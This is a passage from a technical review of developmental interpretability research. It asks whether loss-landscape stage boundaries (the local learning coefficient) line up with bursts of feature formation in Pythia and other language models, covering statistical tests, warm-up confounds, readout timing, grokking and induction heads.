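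The formula also assumes that the shifts are a fair comparison. Harris proved a more conservative bound for shifts without wrapping, but with 31 intervals its lowest possible value is 1/16, or about 0.06, so a test based on it could never reach the usual 5 percent level. Using all 154 Pythia checkpoints would lower the limit for circular shifts to 1/153, but many of the extra shifts would add little information, because a small shift leaves a slowly changing series almost the same. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) describes this problem in brain responses to natural stimuli, where a short recording doesn't provide enough independent shifts.

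A more serious problem is that training changes quickly at first and slowly later, but Harris's proof requires at least one of the series to be stationary, which means that its statistical behaviour is the same throughout. Suppose the number of onsets and the change in the LLC both fall steadily from one interval to the next, for unrelated reasons. If the test measures association by multiplying the two values in each interval and adding the products, the original alignment always gives the largest sum, because it pairs the largest values with each other, the second largest with each other, and so on. With 31 intervals, the test would return 0.03 for any two such series.

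Researchers could subtract a smooth trend from each series and test what remains. This works for a narrow burst late in training, but a burst near step 1,000 may be hard to separate from the rapid change early in training. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) proves an upper bound on the rate of false alarms when two detectors register an event at the same time. Even for stationary series, the bound is about four times the nominal rate in the middle of the series. It can become arbitrarily loose towards the ends, and step 1,000 is only 0.7 percent of the way through Pythia's training on a linear scale.

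### Warm-up as a common cause

If a boundary and a burst line up more often than chance allows, something else may have caused both. The most obvious candidate in early training is learning-rate warm-up. Developers usually begin with very small updates, because large ones can destabilise an untrained network, and then gradually increase the learning rate η. In Pythia, the learning rate rises linearly for the first 1 percent of training, until step 1,430, and then slowly declines.

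Warm-up changes how far the weights can move by a given step. If the learning rate at each step is expressed as a share of its peak, and the warm-up lasts W steps, the total after t steps of warm-up is

t²/(2W).

In Pythia this total is about 92 at step 512 and 350 at step 1,000. By the later checkpoint, the weights have had almost four times as much opportunity to move, although the step count has only about doubled. A burst of onsets in that interval could partly reflect the schedule. The schedule could also affect the LLC estimate, which depends on the gradient and curvature at the weights training has reached.

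Combining several Pythia runs would give smaller p-values without removing this problem, because their shared schedule would produce the same alignment every time.

Olsson and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with induction heads. They distinguished evidence of co-occurrence, where two events happen together, from evidence of co-perturbation, where an experimenter shifts one event and the other shifts with it. When they changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, the improvement in the use of earlier text shifted to match. Changing the warm-up would be less informative if both events shifted, because the warm-up could be acting on each separately. If only one shifted, a close link between them would be unlikely.

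### The reorganisation of Pythia's readout

He and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how the learning rate affects the timing of features, although their features are in weights and not activations. They study the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last activation vector, or hidden state, into a score for every possible next token. Each token v has its own row w_v in this matrix, and its score is the product h · w_v, where h is the hidden state. From one checkpoint to the next, the score changes by

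Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v.

A model may therefore start giving the right answer because its hidden state improved, its readout improved, or both changed.

To track the readout, they fitted a crosscoder to its rows at 32 checkpoints. The crosscoder reconstructs each token's row directly, so it needs no text. Each feature is a direction shared by the rows of a group of tokens. They did this for Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B and for OLMo-2-7B, and the crosscoders explained 81 to 92 percent of the variance in the rows.

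They then computed six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, including how much the decoder norms changed, how far the features rotated, and how many features reached their peak. They combined these into a score that is high only when all six are high. In all three Pythia models, the score was highest between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through training.

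The circular-shift test used 200 draws, each shifting the six series independently. The p-values were 0.005 for the two smaller Pythia models, the lowest that 200 draws allow, and 0.04 for the largest. That minimum is below 1/31 because six series can be misaligned in far more ways than two. In OLMo-2-7B, the highest score came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, at 1 to 3 percent of training, but its p-value was 0.12.

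The date is stable across dictionaries, as 20 of the 21 fitted to Pythia models gave the same window. It is less stable for the largest model. Only 222 of 400 new random samples of its features gave this window, and most of the others gave much later ones.

The window's exact limits mean less than they seem to. He and colleagues fixed its width in advance at half a unit of log₁₀ time, so a window that starts at step 512 has to end near step 1,620. It contains one full checkpoint interval and part of another. The test also has the weakness described above, that all six measures could be high early because everything changes quickly then. The six measures also come from the same dictionary, so they aren't independent evidence about the model.

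Features mainly decay during the window, and there is no burst of feature formation. In Pythia, most early readout features peak between steps 16 and 128, and at most 2 percent of all features peak inside the window. In Pythia-160M, features that had peaked by step 128 still had 98 percent of their maximum strength at step 256, but only 29 percent at step 3,000. This pattern depends partly on which checkpoints the crosscoder is fitted on. About 24 percent of the features in the main Pythia-1B dictionary decay early, compared with 0.02 percent in a dictionary fitted only on checkpoints from step 256 onwards.

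A separate test shows that the readout does gain structure around this time. He and colleagues took 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the lexical database WordNet and trained linear probes to recognise each category from the readout rows. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy rose from chance (50 percent) at initialisation to 87 percent at the end. All 35 categories became recognisable by step 1,000, and 33 had their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. When they kept variants such as "dog" and "Dog" from appearing in both the training and test sets, 34 categories were still recognisable by step 1,000. Much of this organisation therefore developed before the window began.

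### Information that the outputs do not yet show

A slow readout can make a model's abilities appear later in its outputs than in its hidden states. He et al. tested this with phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". They trained a linear probe to tell from the hidden state whether the subject was singular or plural. At step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, the probe was right 93 percent of the time, while the model chose the correct verb only 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing. Readouts from other intermediate checkpoints did no better. By step 2,000, both the probe and the model scored 100 percent.

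The probe result is convincing here because a probe on the untrained model scored only 60 percent. It is less convincing for identifying who receives an object, where a probe on the untrained model already scored about 93 percent. Random networks preserve a lot of information about their input, so a probe that outperforms the model's output doesn't always show that the model has learned something it can't yet express. The delay is also hard to measure for simple agreement, because the model's own accuracy had already risen by the next checkpoint, step 1,000.

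In another test, the team combined Pythia-1B's hidden states from one checkpoint with the readout from another. The readout from step 1,000 lowered the loss on hidden states from step 512 by 0.15, and on those from step 256 by 1.50. But most of the text was in languages other than English, and Pythia was trained mainly on English. On the English part, the step-1,000 readout raised the loss on the step-256 hidden states by 0.73. The best readout for those states came from step 512 and lowered the loss by only 0.05, so the lag is real but small for ordinary English text.

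This matters for alignment because researchers often use a model's outputs to decide what developed in a stage. Several of the tests that Hoogland and colleagues matched to LLC stages, such as the comparison with token-pair frequencies, depend on the model's predictions. If the readout lags behind the hidden features that support an ability, those features may form in one stage while the ability becomes visible in the next.

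### Changing the learning rate on purpose

To find out what controls the readout's timing, He and colleagues trained four 31-million-parameter models. All four started from the same weights and saw the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, and the fourth had a warm-up of 715 steps instead of 1,430. They saved 16 checkpoints from each run, mostly at powers of two, and fitted three crosscoders per run.

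| Run | Median step at which features peak | Step with the largest change in decoder norms | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout learning rate × 0.25 | 128 | 2,048 | 3.41 |
| Baseline | 64 | 1,024 | 3.38 |
| Baseline with half the warm-up | 64 | 1,024 | 3.35 |
| Readout learning rate × 4 | 32 | 512 | 3.37 |

Each fourfold increase in the readout's learning rate moved both dates one checkpoint earlier and shortened the period in which a probe could extract more from the hidden states than the outputs showed. At step 128, the run with the fastest readout had a loss 1.20 lower than the baseline, but by the end the four runs were within 0.06 of one another. The large change in the timing of development therefore had little effect on final performance.

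Halving the warm-up moved neither date, but this does not rule out warm-up as a cause, because the checkpoints were too far apart to show the expected shift. Suppose the readout changes most when its accumulated learning rate reaches a certain total. During warm-up this total grows with the square of the step count, so multiplying the learning rate by four should halve the time needed, which is what happened. Halving the warm-up only doubles the learning rate at each step, so the time should shrink by a factor of √2, and an event at step 1,024 would move to about step 724.

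No checkpoint lies between steps 512 and 1,024, so any change between them is recorded at step 1,024. In the baseline run, the changes just before and just after step 1,024 were almost equal, so the event was probably centred near that step. If it had moved to step 724, it would still have been recorded at step 1,024. The median peak would have moved by the same factor, from step 64 to about step 45, which also falls between two checkpoints.

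The shorter warm-up did reduce the share of features that persisted throughout training from 40 percent to 1 percent, although He and colleagues warn that these shares are sensitive to the rules that define them. It also narrowed the early gap between probe and output, as a faster readout did. The researchers limit their conclusion about warm-up to the checkpoints they had. The experiment rules out a large effect on the timing of readout features, such as a fourfold shift, but not a modest one. Each condition had only one training run.

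### How far this applies to features in activations

Ge and colleagues found a burst of features near step 1,000 in activations from a middle layer. Their crosscoder reads these activations directly, so a slow readout, which can keep an ability from showing in the outputs, can't keep the crosscoder from detecting a feature.

The readout can still affect when such features form. During training, the signal that tells the hidden layers how to change passes back through the readout. For a single prediction, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last hidden state is

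Σ_v (p_v − y_v) w_v,

where p_v is the probability that the model gave to token v, and y_v is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The signal is thus a weighted sum of readout rows. While rows for similar words are still unorganised, the hidden layers receive little consistent pressure to treat those words alike. A faster readout could therefore bring forward the formation of features in the layers below. He and colleagues note that their intervention changed the hidden states as well as the readout, but they did not fit a crosscoder to the activations of the 31-million-parameter models. Whether the burst in activations would move with the readout's learning rate or with the warm-up is unknown.

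The similar dates in the two studies are weak evidence of a connection. Both used the same 32 Pythia checkpoints, so any event between steps 512 and 1,000 would get the same date in both. The events also differ in kind, since many readout features were decaying when most of the activation features began to form.

The LLC of a whole model depends on all its weights, including the readout weights, which make up about 42 percent of the parameters in the 31-million-parameter models and about 10 percent in Pythia-1B. If an LLC curve for Pythia had a boundary near step 1,000, the boundary could mark a change in the readout, even if the burst in the middle layers happened at the same time. Estimating the LLC with the readout weights held fixed would help to distinguish a change in the readout from one in the middle layers.

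## The evidence on whether boundaries and bursts coincide

No study yet appears to have estimated a landscape measure and tracked features on the same checkpoints of one language model, so all the evidence on whether stage boundaries and bursts coincide is indirect. Structures tend to appear in the same order whichever method is used to date them, but the dates often disagree, in one case by a factor of ten or more.

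### Studies that come close

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) compares groups of tokens found through the loss landscape with SAE features. The groups are based on susceptibilities, which measure how the local behaviour of a model's components responds to a small change in the data. Of the 510 groups, 259 had a matching feature, defined as one active on at least 80 percent of the group's tokens. Nearly all of these features were active on less than 5 percent of the tokens in other groups, so the matches are specific. The groups came from Pythia-14M and the SAEs from Pythia-70M, so the comparison shows that the two methods can find similar structure, but not that they would place its appearance at the same point in training.

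An exploratory post, *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions*, estimates the local learning coefficient (LLC) of altered versions of a network. These estimates separated SAE features from random directions better than all but one of the alternative metrics. This is evidence that the loss landscape contains information about features, but the estimates are static, so they don't show when features form.

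Bayazit (2026) tracked features over time in *Crosscoding Through Time*, training crosscoders on sets of three checkpoints from periods when the model's performance and representations shifted noticeably. This is close to using a stage detector to decide where to look for new features, except that the detector was not a measure of the loss landscape. Choosing checkpoints this way also makes features likely to change between them, so the results can't show whether features change less elsewhere.

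Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, combines a landscape signal with SAE features from Pythia-160M, but the language model is frozen and only the SAE is training. The signal comes from a small probe that tries to sort activations into clusters. As long as the probe's precision β (how tight it assumes the clusters to be) is low, its best solution is to put every cluster centre at the average activation. This solution becomes unstable when β exceeds

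β_c = 1/λ_max,

where λ_max is the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. At that point, the curvature of the probe's loss turns negative in some directions and the centres can separate.

In a separate experiment on modular arithmetic, β passed β_c within about 40 training steps, but test accuracy only started to rise roughly 8,400 steps later. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, controlled the delay. It scaled as the weight decay to the power −1.23, so ten times as much weight decay made the delay about 17 times shorter. Three runs without weight decay never made the transition. Yang's signal isn't the LLC, and it depends on the probe's loss rather than the network's. Still, the experiment illustrates that an instability can be present thousands of steps before its visible consequence, so a test that requires two events to happen at the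 same time can miss a causal link between them.

### Toy models with known features

Toy models avoid the problem of finding features, because the experimenter supplies them as inputs. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied small autoencoders that squeeze several features through two dimensions. They found that arrangements of features in regular polygons are critical points of the loss. During training, the networks moved abruptly from one arrangement to another, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at the same time. In general, the loss fell and the LLC rose. Hoogland and colleagues say that before their study, the link between degeneracy and development had been tested only in toy models.

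This is the clearest case of a landscape measure and a feature change coinciding, but the change is mostly a rearrangement of existing features. Suppose a network that stores four features as a square adds a fifth and forms a pentagon. Even if the new feature arrives in the most convenient place, two of the older features must turn by 9 degrees and the other two by 27. A count of feature onsets would record one event, but the LLC would reflect the new positions of all five features. A sharp change in the LLC of a large model might likewise accompany few new features and many rotated ones.

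An informal experiment posted online in 2026 suggests that such clean transitions may not be typical. Its author trained the same kind of autoencoder with 20 random seeds and tracked the effective rank of the weights, a measure of how evenly they use the two dimensions. The rank levelled off and then jumped, from around 1.81 to 2.00, in only about a quarter of the runs. The LLC was higher at these clean jumps than at randomly chosen points in the same run, but the features had emerged much earlier, around step 700. If this result holds up, the LLC in these networks reflects how the features share the available space and mostly doesn't detect their first appearance.

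The same author varied sparsity, the fraction of the time each feature is absent. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network stores only two features and has no superposition, yet the LLC drifted about three times as much as at 0.7, where superposition does occur. The author concluded that LLC drift does not track the formation of circuits.

That conclusion is too strong if applied to stage boundaries. The plateau rule identifies boundaries by pauses in the LLC curve, which total drift doesn't measure. A curve that rises by only 10 has an internal boundary if it pauses halfway, while a steady rise of 30 has none. Learning two features without superposition is also development, and it should restrict the weights and raise the LLC.

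The estimator may also explain part of the difference. Each feature is present 70 percent of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30 percent of the time at a sparsity of 0.7. Errors on a feature therefore contribute about 2.3 times as much to the average loss at the lower sparsity, which increases the curvature of the loss around a solution. A localised LLC estimate depends on curvature in practice, so it could drift more for this reason alone.

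The early emergence of features and the rarity of clean jumps are harder to dismiss, although they come from one person's small experiment. They at least make it risky to generalize from a single toy run in which a boundary and a burst coincide.

### Grokking and specialised attention heads

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs poorly on new examples for a long time before suddenly improving. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tracked the LLC through this process in a two-layer network trained to add numbers modulo 53. They used 100 random seeds and estimated the LLC from the training data alone.

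The LLC rose to a peak, then fell while accuracy on new examples climbed and training accuracy stayed the same. Under the plateau rule, the peak would be a stage boundary and the improvement would belong to the stage after it. This fits the expectation that development happens between boundaries. But the LLC kept falling after accuracy reached its maximum, so the next boundary comes after the visible change ends.

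Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, a measure of curvature. It closely followed the LLC until the end of the transition, then rose while the LLC kept falling. Either would have detected the improvement, but the two measures would have put the end of the stage at different points.

These results match the LLC to accuracy, not to features. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that during grokking, the internal circuit for modular addition develops before accuracy on new examples jumps. A boundary close to the jump could therefore come well after the first relevant features appear. To check this, researchers would need to estimate the LLC and measure the strength of the circuit's components in the same training run.

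The study's theory doesn't settle the timing either. Cullen and colleagues derive formulas for the LLC of memorising and generalising solutions. For a network with K hidden units that adds modulo p, the memorising value is at most ½pK and the generic generalising value is ½K(3p − 1). With p = 53 and K = 1,024, as in the main experiment, these are about 27,100 and 80,900, so the formulas taken at face value imply that the LLC rises as the network moves from memorising to generalising.

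The formulas do not predict the observed fall, but two qualifications make them consistent with it. The memorising formula treats the hidden weights as frozen, so it leaves out many of the weights that the generalising formula counts. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network may effectively use only some of its hidden units, which lowers the generalising value. That value would fall below the upper limit for memorising only if the network used fewer than 344 of its 1,024 hidden units.

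The LLC can also fall as attention heads develop. In the regression model of Hoogland and colleagues, several heads came to concentrate their attention on particular positions, almost regardless of the input, and the LLC stages lined up closely with changes in how concentrated this attention was. If a head always ignores a position, the weights that process information from that position no longer matter, which should lower the LLC. This reasoning doesn't cover heads that attend to the previous token, because their queries together still use every earlier position. It is also unclear whether any head ignored a position completely enough for the reasoning to apply.

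*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* reports a similar pattern, in which the LLC falls as heads specialise in different ranges of numbers. Looking for bursts only where the LLC rises would miss this kind of development, so researchers should test for changes in either direction or state in advance which direction they expect.

### Language models compared in tokens

For language models, the best available comparison is between the LLC stages of Hoogland and colleagues' small model and the features of the Pythia models. The table shows when three developments occurred, in billions of tokens, counting each step as 102,400 tokens for the small model and about 2.1 million for Pythia. The feature dates are Ge and colleagues' for Pythia-6.9B.

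| Development | Small model | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from token-pair frequencies | Closest match near 0.09 | Before about 2.1 |
| Previous-token structure | Heads, 0.67 to 1.74 | Features, 2.1 to 10.5 |
| Induction structure | Heads, 0.87 to 1.74 | Most features, 21 to 210 |

The order is the same in both, but this is weak evidence for a link between the LLC and features. Previous-token structure has to come before induction, which leaves three possible orders, so one chosen at random would match a third of the time. The actual chance of a match is probably higher, because almost any language model should learn token-pair frequencies first, since they require no communication between positions.

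The dates are more informative, and they don't match. Measured in tokens, previous-token structure starts about three times later in Pythia than in the small model, and induction structure starts about 24 times later, so no single conversion factor could match both. Measured as a share of training completed, the induction periods overlap, at 17 to 34 percent of the run in the small model and 7 to 70 percent in Pythia. But previous-token structure then begins at 13 percent in the small model and 0.7 percent in Pythia.

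Pythia's main burst of feature formation, between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, fits better. It overlaps with the stage in which the small model's induction heads formed, as we would expect if features form between LLC boundaries. But the overlap could easily be a coincidence, because the Pythia model has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the small model and was trained with much larger batches.

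Two differences in training further complicate the comparison. The small model's learning rate was constant, while Pythia's was still rising during its burst, so learning-rate warm-up might explain Pythia's burst but can't explain the small model's stages. The small model also used a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this made its first plateau more prominent, since each pair of tokens is more common when there are fewer tokens. Pythia has a much larger vocabulary, so its LLC curve might have no clear plateau at the corresponding point.

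### A second measurement of early feature formation

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, provide independent evidence that many features form early in Pythia. They trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and matched features between neighbouring checkpoints by how similarly the features responded to the same text. The rate at which new features appeared fell about fortyfold within roughly the first 1 percent of training.

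How far the rate of new features falls depends heavily on whether time is measured in steps or on a log scale. The first interval runs from step 0 to step 1,000, and the second from step 1,000 to step 10,000. If the rate per step is 40 times lower in the second interval, that interval still contains between a fifth and a quarter as many new features as the first, because it is nine times as long. Per unit of log time, counted from step 1, the rate in the first interval is only about 1.5 times the rate in the second. The data also can't show a narrow burst near step 1,000, because the whole period before that step is one interval.

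Matching separately trained SAEs also adds some false births, because Stecher and colleagues count any feature without a close enough match as new. They count only features active on at least 0.5 percent of tokens, so their results leave out most rare, specific features.

Stecher and colleagues' more useful finding for stage boundaries is that a feature's direction can keep changing after the feature appears. They identified 51 long-lived features in Pythia-160M, 37 of which were already present at step 1,000. Removing all 51 from the final model raised the loss by 0.90. By step 1,000, these features already responded to much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones. Giving the features their directions from step 1,000, while leaving the rest of the final model unchanged, raised the loss by 0.96, about as much as removing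 them.

Stecher and colleagues conclude that a feature's function settles before its direction, and that most of its importance comes from the later adjustment. If so, a landscape measure might respond mainly to the adjustment, long after a feature tracker has recorded the onset. The experiment doesn't fully establish their conclusion, because the rest of the model also changed after step 1,000. An old direction could have worked well in the old model and fail in the new one because later layers now read from a different direction. Another useful test would be to put the final directions into the model at step 1,000. If they also raised the loss there, the features and the layers that read them probably changed together.

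### Why induction features appear so late

The largest disagreement in dates, between induction heads and induction features, occurs within the Pythia family. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) measured when the heads formed in Pythia-1B and two other models of similar size, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu used artificial sequences in which a random token recurs, and calculated the ratio of each head's attention to the token after the earlier occurrence to its attention to other positions. Xu counted a head as an induction head if this ratio, called its selectivity, exceeded 50.

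In Pythia-1B, the head that was most selective at the end of training had a selectivity of 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion. The gap between those checkpoints is wide, but a second set of measurements narrows it. At step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, the most selective head in the model already had a value of 125. Strong induction heads therefore existed by then. (One of Xu's tables implies that a head had passed the threshold by 0.5 billion tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the others.)

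Most induction features in Pythia-6.9B appeared at least ten times later. Model size probably doesn't explain such a large gap, because Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed in a similar window of training in models of different sizes.

One plausible explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Xu counted only 3 to 6 induction heads per model at the strict threshold, but a single head can perform induction for any token. Ge and colleagues identified 827 induction features, each of which may be specific to a token or a type of context. The general mechanism could form early, and specific features that use it or refine its output could then develop over much of training.

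Another possibility is that the heads change. Xu compared the induction heads present when the circuit first formed with those at the end of training. Of all the heads in the two groups in Pythia-1B, only about a third were in both. One of the final heads showed no induction at first and reached a selectivity of 113 by the end. The three final heads were not all above the threshold at once until 80 billion tokens, which is within the period when induction features appeared in the larger model. If late heads write their results in new directions, a crosscoder could record new features even though the model could already do induction.

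This turnover is less complete than attention patterns suggest. Xu removed groups of heads and found that some still contributed to induction after their selectivity had faded. These had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token and so help with the first half of the task. Heads that had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token of the text, no longer contributed. Sinks grew from 11 percent of Pythia-1B's heads at about 6 billion tokens to 46 percent at 80 billion, so the model's attention was changing a great deal at the time.

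Feature splitting in the crosscoder, described earlier, could also be responsible. Ge and colleagues examined only one layer, so induction features in other layers might have formed earlier in training.

The first two explanations seem the most likely, and both may be true. An experiment could separate them by removing the early heads and the late heads in turn at several checkpoints and recording which induction features weaken. The model is building on an old mechanism if the late features depend on the early heads, and replacing it if they depend on the late heads.

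"Induction" refers to different events in the two literatures, so an LLC stage that ends when induction heads have formed would not be wrong just because most induction features appear later. A fair comparison would require tracking the heads, the features and the LLC in the same run, and deciding beforehand whether the stage boundary should match the heads or the features.

Even for one head, the date assigned to its development depends on the measurement. Xu also measured the participation ratio of each head's outputs, which is roughly the number of independent directions they vary in. For the most selective head in Pythia-1B, it rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, while the head's induction selectivity was still below 1. Every final induction head Xu examined showed a similar early rise. The rise isn't specific to induction, so it could not be used to identify these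 heads in advance, but it suggests that a head's outputs change substantially before the attention pattern researchers use to date it appears.

### Sharp totals from gradual parts

The loss can change sharply without a burst of features. In *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied how induction heads form in transformers trained on artificial data. They held chosen activations fixed throughout training, so that some parts of the mechanism were in place from the start while the network learned the others. This let them identify three subcircuits, each useless for induction without the others, whose interaction produces the sudden drop in loss.

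A small calculation illustrates why this leads to a sharp change. Suppose performance depends on the product of three parts, a, b and c, and training minimises ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent with very small steps then changes a as

da/dt = bc(1 − abc),

with matching equations for b and c. While the other two parts are small, a has little reason to grow. If all three start at 0.1, each takes until time 6.7 to reach 30 percent of its final size, and at that point the product is still below 3 percent. The product then climbs from 10 to 90 percent between about times 8 and 10.

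With an onset threshold of 30 percent, a feature tracker would date the onset of all three parts well before the drop in loss. If the parts started at different sizes, their onsets would also be spread out. For a circuit like this, we should therefore expect a few scattered onsets followed by a sharp transition, with no burst. Conversely, the loss curve could stay smooth while thousands of features form if each makes a small, independent contribution.

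Counting features that pass a threshold can also make a gradual change look sharp. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that were attention sinks rose from 7 percent at 117 billion tokens to 70 percent at 264 billion, which Xu describes as a sharp phase transition. Xu counts a head as a sink once its selectivity for the first token exceeds 30, so the share would have jumped in the same way if many heads had risen gradually from 20 to 40 over that interval. The interval also covers about 5 percent of the training run, so the change is sharp only relative to the checkpoint spacing.

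To distinguish these cases, researchers need each feature's strength curve as well as the number of onsets. If a boundary marks a collective change, many curves should steepen together in the stage after it. If it reflects an interaction between parts that develop gradually, the curves could stay smooth. Fixing one part in advance, as Singh and colleagues did, should then move the transition earlier or make it less abrupt.

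## Why a landscape measure cannot name what formed

Even if stage boundaries and bursts of feature formation turned out to coincide, a curve of the local learning coefficient (LLC) would not show which features had formed. Hoogland and colleagues accept this about their own method, writing that once it detects a change, "it remains to interpret the change". Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, likewise write that such measurements can't by themselves identify the computation behind a change in geometry. An argument with three premises explains why:

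1. An LLC curve gives one number per checkpoint for the whole model.
2. Different structures can change that number by the same amount.
3. If we relabel the properties of the input and permute the weights to match, the loss landscape keeps its shape. Every purely geometric measure then keeps its value, although the features now mean something different.

### One number for many structures

Doubling the LLC gives a rough count of the constrained directions in weight space, whatever the model uses them for. By this count, the small language model of Hoogland and colleagues gained about 53 of them while it learned token-pair frequencies, and about 45 while it learned longer phrases and began to use position. Neither number is enough to tell what the model had learned. Falls are equally ambiguous, since the LLC fell both while previous-token heads formed in the language model and while normalisation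 weights collapsed in the regression model. Changes can also partly cancel, so a rise of 30 in one layer and a fall of 20 in another look the same as a rise of 10.

A whole curve contains more information than a single value, and its shape might help identify what formed. All five language models that Hoogland and colleagues trained went through the same first four stages, so if a sixth model produced a curve of the same shape, one could reasonably guess that induction heads formed in the fourth stage. But the guess would depend on earlier tests that linked this part of the curve to induction heads. It might also fail for a slightly different model. Their one-layer model learned token-pair frequencies by the same step as the two-layer model, but its LLC was falling at the time while the two-layer model's was rising.

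Hoogland and colleagues see the LLC's generality as an advantage. Researchers who already understand a mechanism can design a measure that tracks it through training, but it misses everything else. The LLC can detect a development that nobody anticipated because its definition doesn't refer to any mechanism. For the same reason, a change in the LLC doesn't identify what developed.

### Two interchangeable features

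A toy model shows how relabelling works. Suppose a network's inputs have two properties, being in French and mentioning a dog, which vary independently and are equally common. One weight, a, carries the first property into the network and out again, so the network reports French with strength a². Another weight, b, does the same for dogs. The correct strength is 1 for both, and training minimises

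L(a, b) = ½(1 − a²)² + ½(1 − b²)².

Swapping a and b leaves the formula unchanged. In one run, a starts at 0.1 and b at 0.001. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the network half-learns French at time 1.15 and dogs at time 3.45, and the loss levels off near ½ between these times. In a second run, a starts at 0.001 and b at 0.1. The loss has the same plateau and two drops, but the network learns dogs first.

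Throughout training, the second run has the first run's weights with a and b exchanged, and the loss surface around them is a mirror image. The curvature and the volume of low-loss weights are so equal in the two runs, as is any LLC based on them. The LLC estimates also agree on average, because the sampler's noise level and the strength of its pull towards the checkpoint are the same for every weight. These measurements therefore cannot be used to tell which run learned French first.

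To state this generally, write σ for a relabelling of the inputs, P for the matching permutation of the weights, and L_σ for the loss on the relabelled data. Then, for every setting w of the weights,

L_σ(Pw) = L(w).

Any measure that depends only on the shape of the surface has the same value at w on the original surface as at Pw on the new one.

Real features are rarely so interchangeable. Suppose French is more common than dogs and counts three times as much in the loss. The loss then drops by 1.5 when the network learns French and by 0.5 when it learns dogs, so someone who knows the data can tell the two events apart. The true LLC still can't distinguish them, because each feature contributes 1/2 however steep the loss is in its direction. But with the sampler settings that Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model, the imperfect estimate would distinguish them, with French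 contributing about 0.36 and dogs about 0.23.

However, this identification relies on knowing which property is more common. If dogs counted three times as much as French in the dataset, the surface would have the same shape but the names would be swapped.

The same construction works for a language model. We can apply one random permutation of the small model's 5,000-token vocabulary to every training text and rearrange the input and output weights to match. The texts become gibberish, but the model predicts them exactly as well as it predicted the originals, and its loss landscape keeps its shape. A feature that responded to French now responds to the permuted French, which no reader would recognise.

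After the tokens are relabelled, the rearranged model still has an induction circuit, because copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token doesn't depend on which tokens are involved. So relabelling shows that geometry can't reveal what a feature stands for, but leaves open whether it can reveal how a computation is organised. A whole-model LLC can't reveal that organisation either, because it is only one number, but a more detailed measure might.

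### Measuring one head or one kind of text

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) refines the LLC in two ways. The weight-refined LLC samples only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code, instead of the training text. Researchers can combine the two.

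The team applied these measures to the 16 attention heads of the same small language model. The heads' curves start out similar and then diverge. Using only the curves, a standard clustering algorithm sorted the heads into groups that matched types the team had separately identified by studying the heads' behaviour: previous-token, current-token, induction and multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of usually three or four tokens, which may have gaps between them. The team classed every head that fitted none of the other types as a multigram head, because removing such heads mainly harms the prediction of multigrams.

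Unlike a whole-model curve, the clustering shows which heads develop alike. But it doesn't label the groups, and the team knew which one contained the induction heads only from the behavioural tests.

Measuring the LLC on different data comes closer to identifying what formed. Code often repeats variable names and syntax, so the team correctly predicted that induction heads would have higher LLCs on code than on the training text, and that multigram heads would have lower ones. At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost equal LLCs on the training text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code, which suggested that it specialised in patterns common in code. When the team removed each head in turn, the predictions that suffered most from the loss of this head involved more punctuation and special characters, so the LLC had correctly indicated something about what the head does.

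The team also used refined LLCs to find a circuit that nobody had described. They used a one-layer transformer, which can learn only fairly simple multigrams, to define a new data distribution, and measured each head's LLC on it. During the third stage of training, the values began to fall for multigram heads in the first layer while they rose in the second. A whole-model total can hide such opposite movements. The team hypothesised that the first-layer heads were shifting from simple multigrams to supporting the second layer.

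The team needed other methods to test this. They removed a first-layer head at step 8,500 and again at the end of training, and found that its removal made different predictions worse at each point. They also disrupted only the signal that first-layer multigram heads send to a bracket-matching head in the second layer, which made the model worse at closing nested brackets. They found, too, that the second-layer heads increasingly read from the parts of the activation vector that the first-layer heads write to. In Daniel Filan's interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland said that the refined LLC gave the kind of signal that "can set you off", but that the team still relied on removing heads to verify the circuit. He also thought that other techniques could have sorted the heads into types.

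### A test against a known circuit

Ji and colleagues tested whether a component's geometry indicates its role in a larger model, Pythia-1B. Using only interventions, they identified a circuit for matching nested brackets, which involves 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP layers. At all 154 checkpoints, they then measured how steeply the model's predictions on bracket strings shift as each component's weights change. They compared this steepness with how much removing the component changed the predictions.

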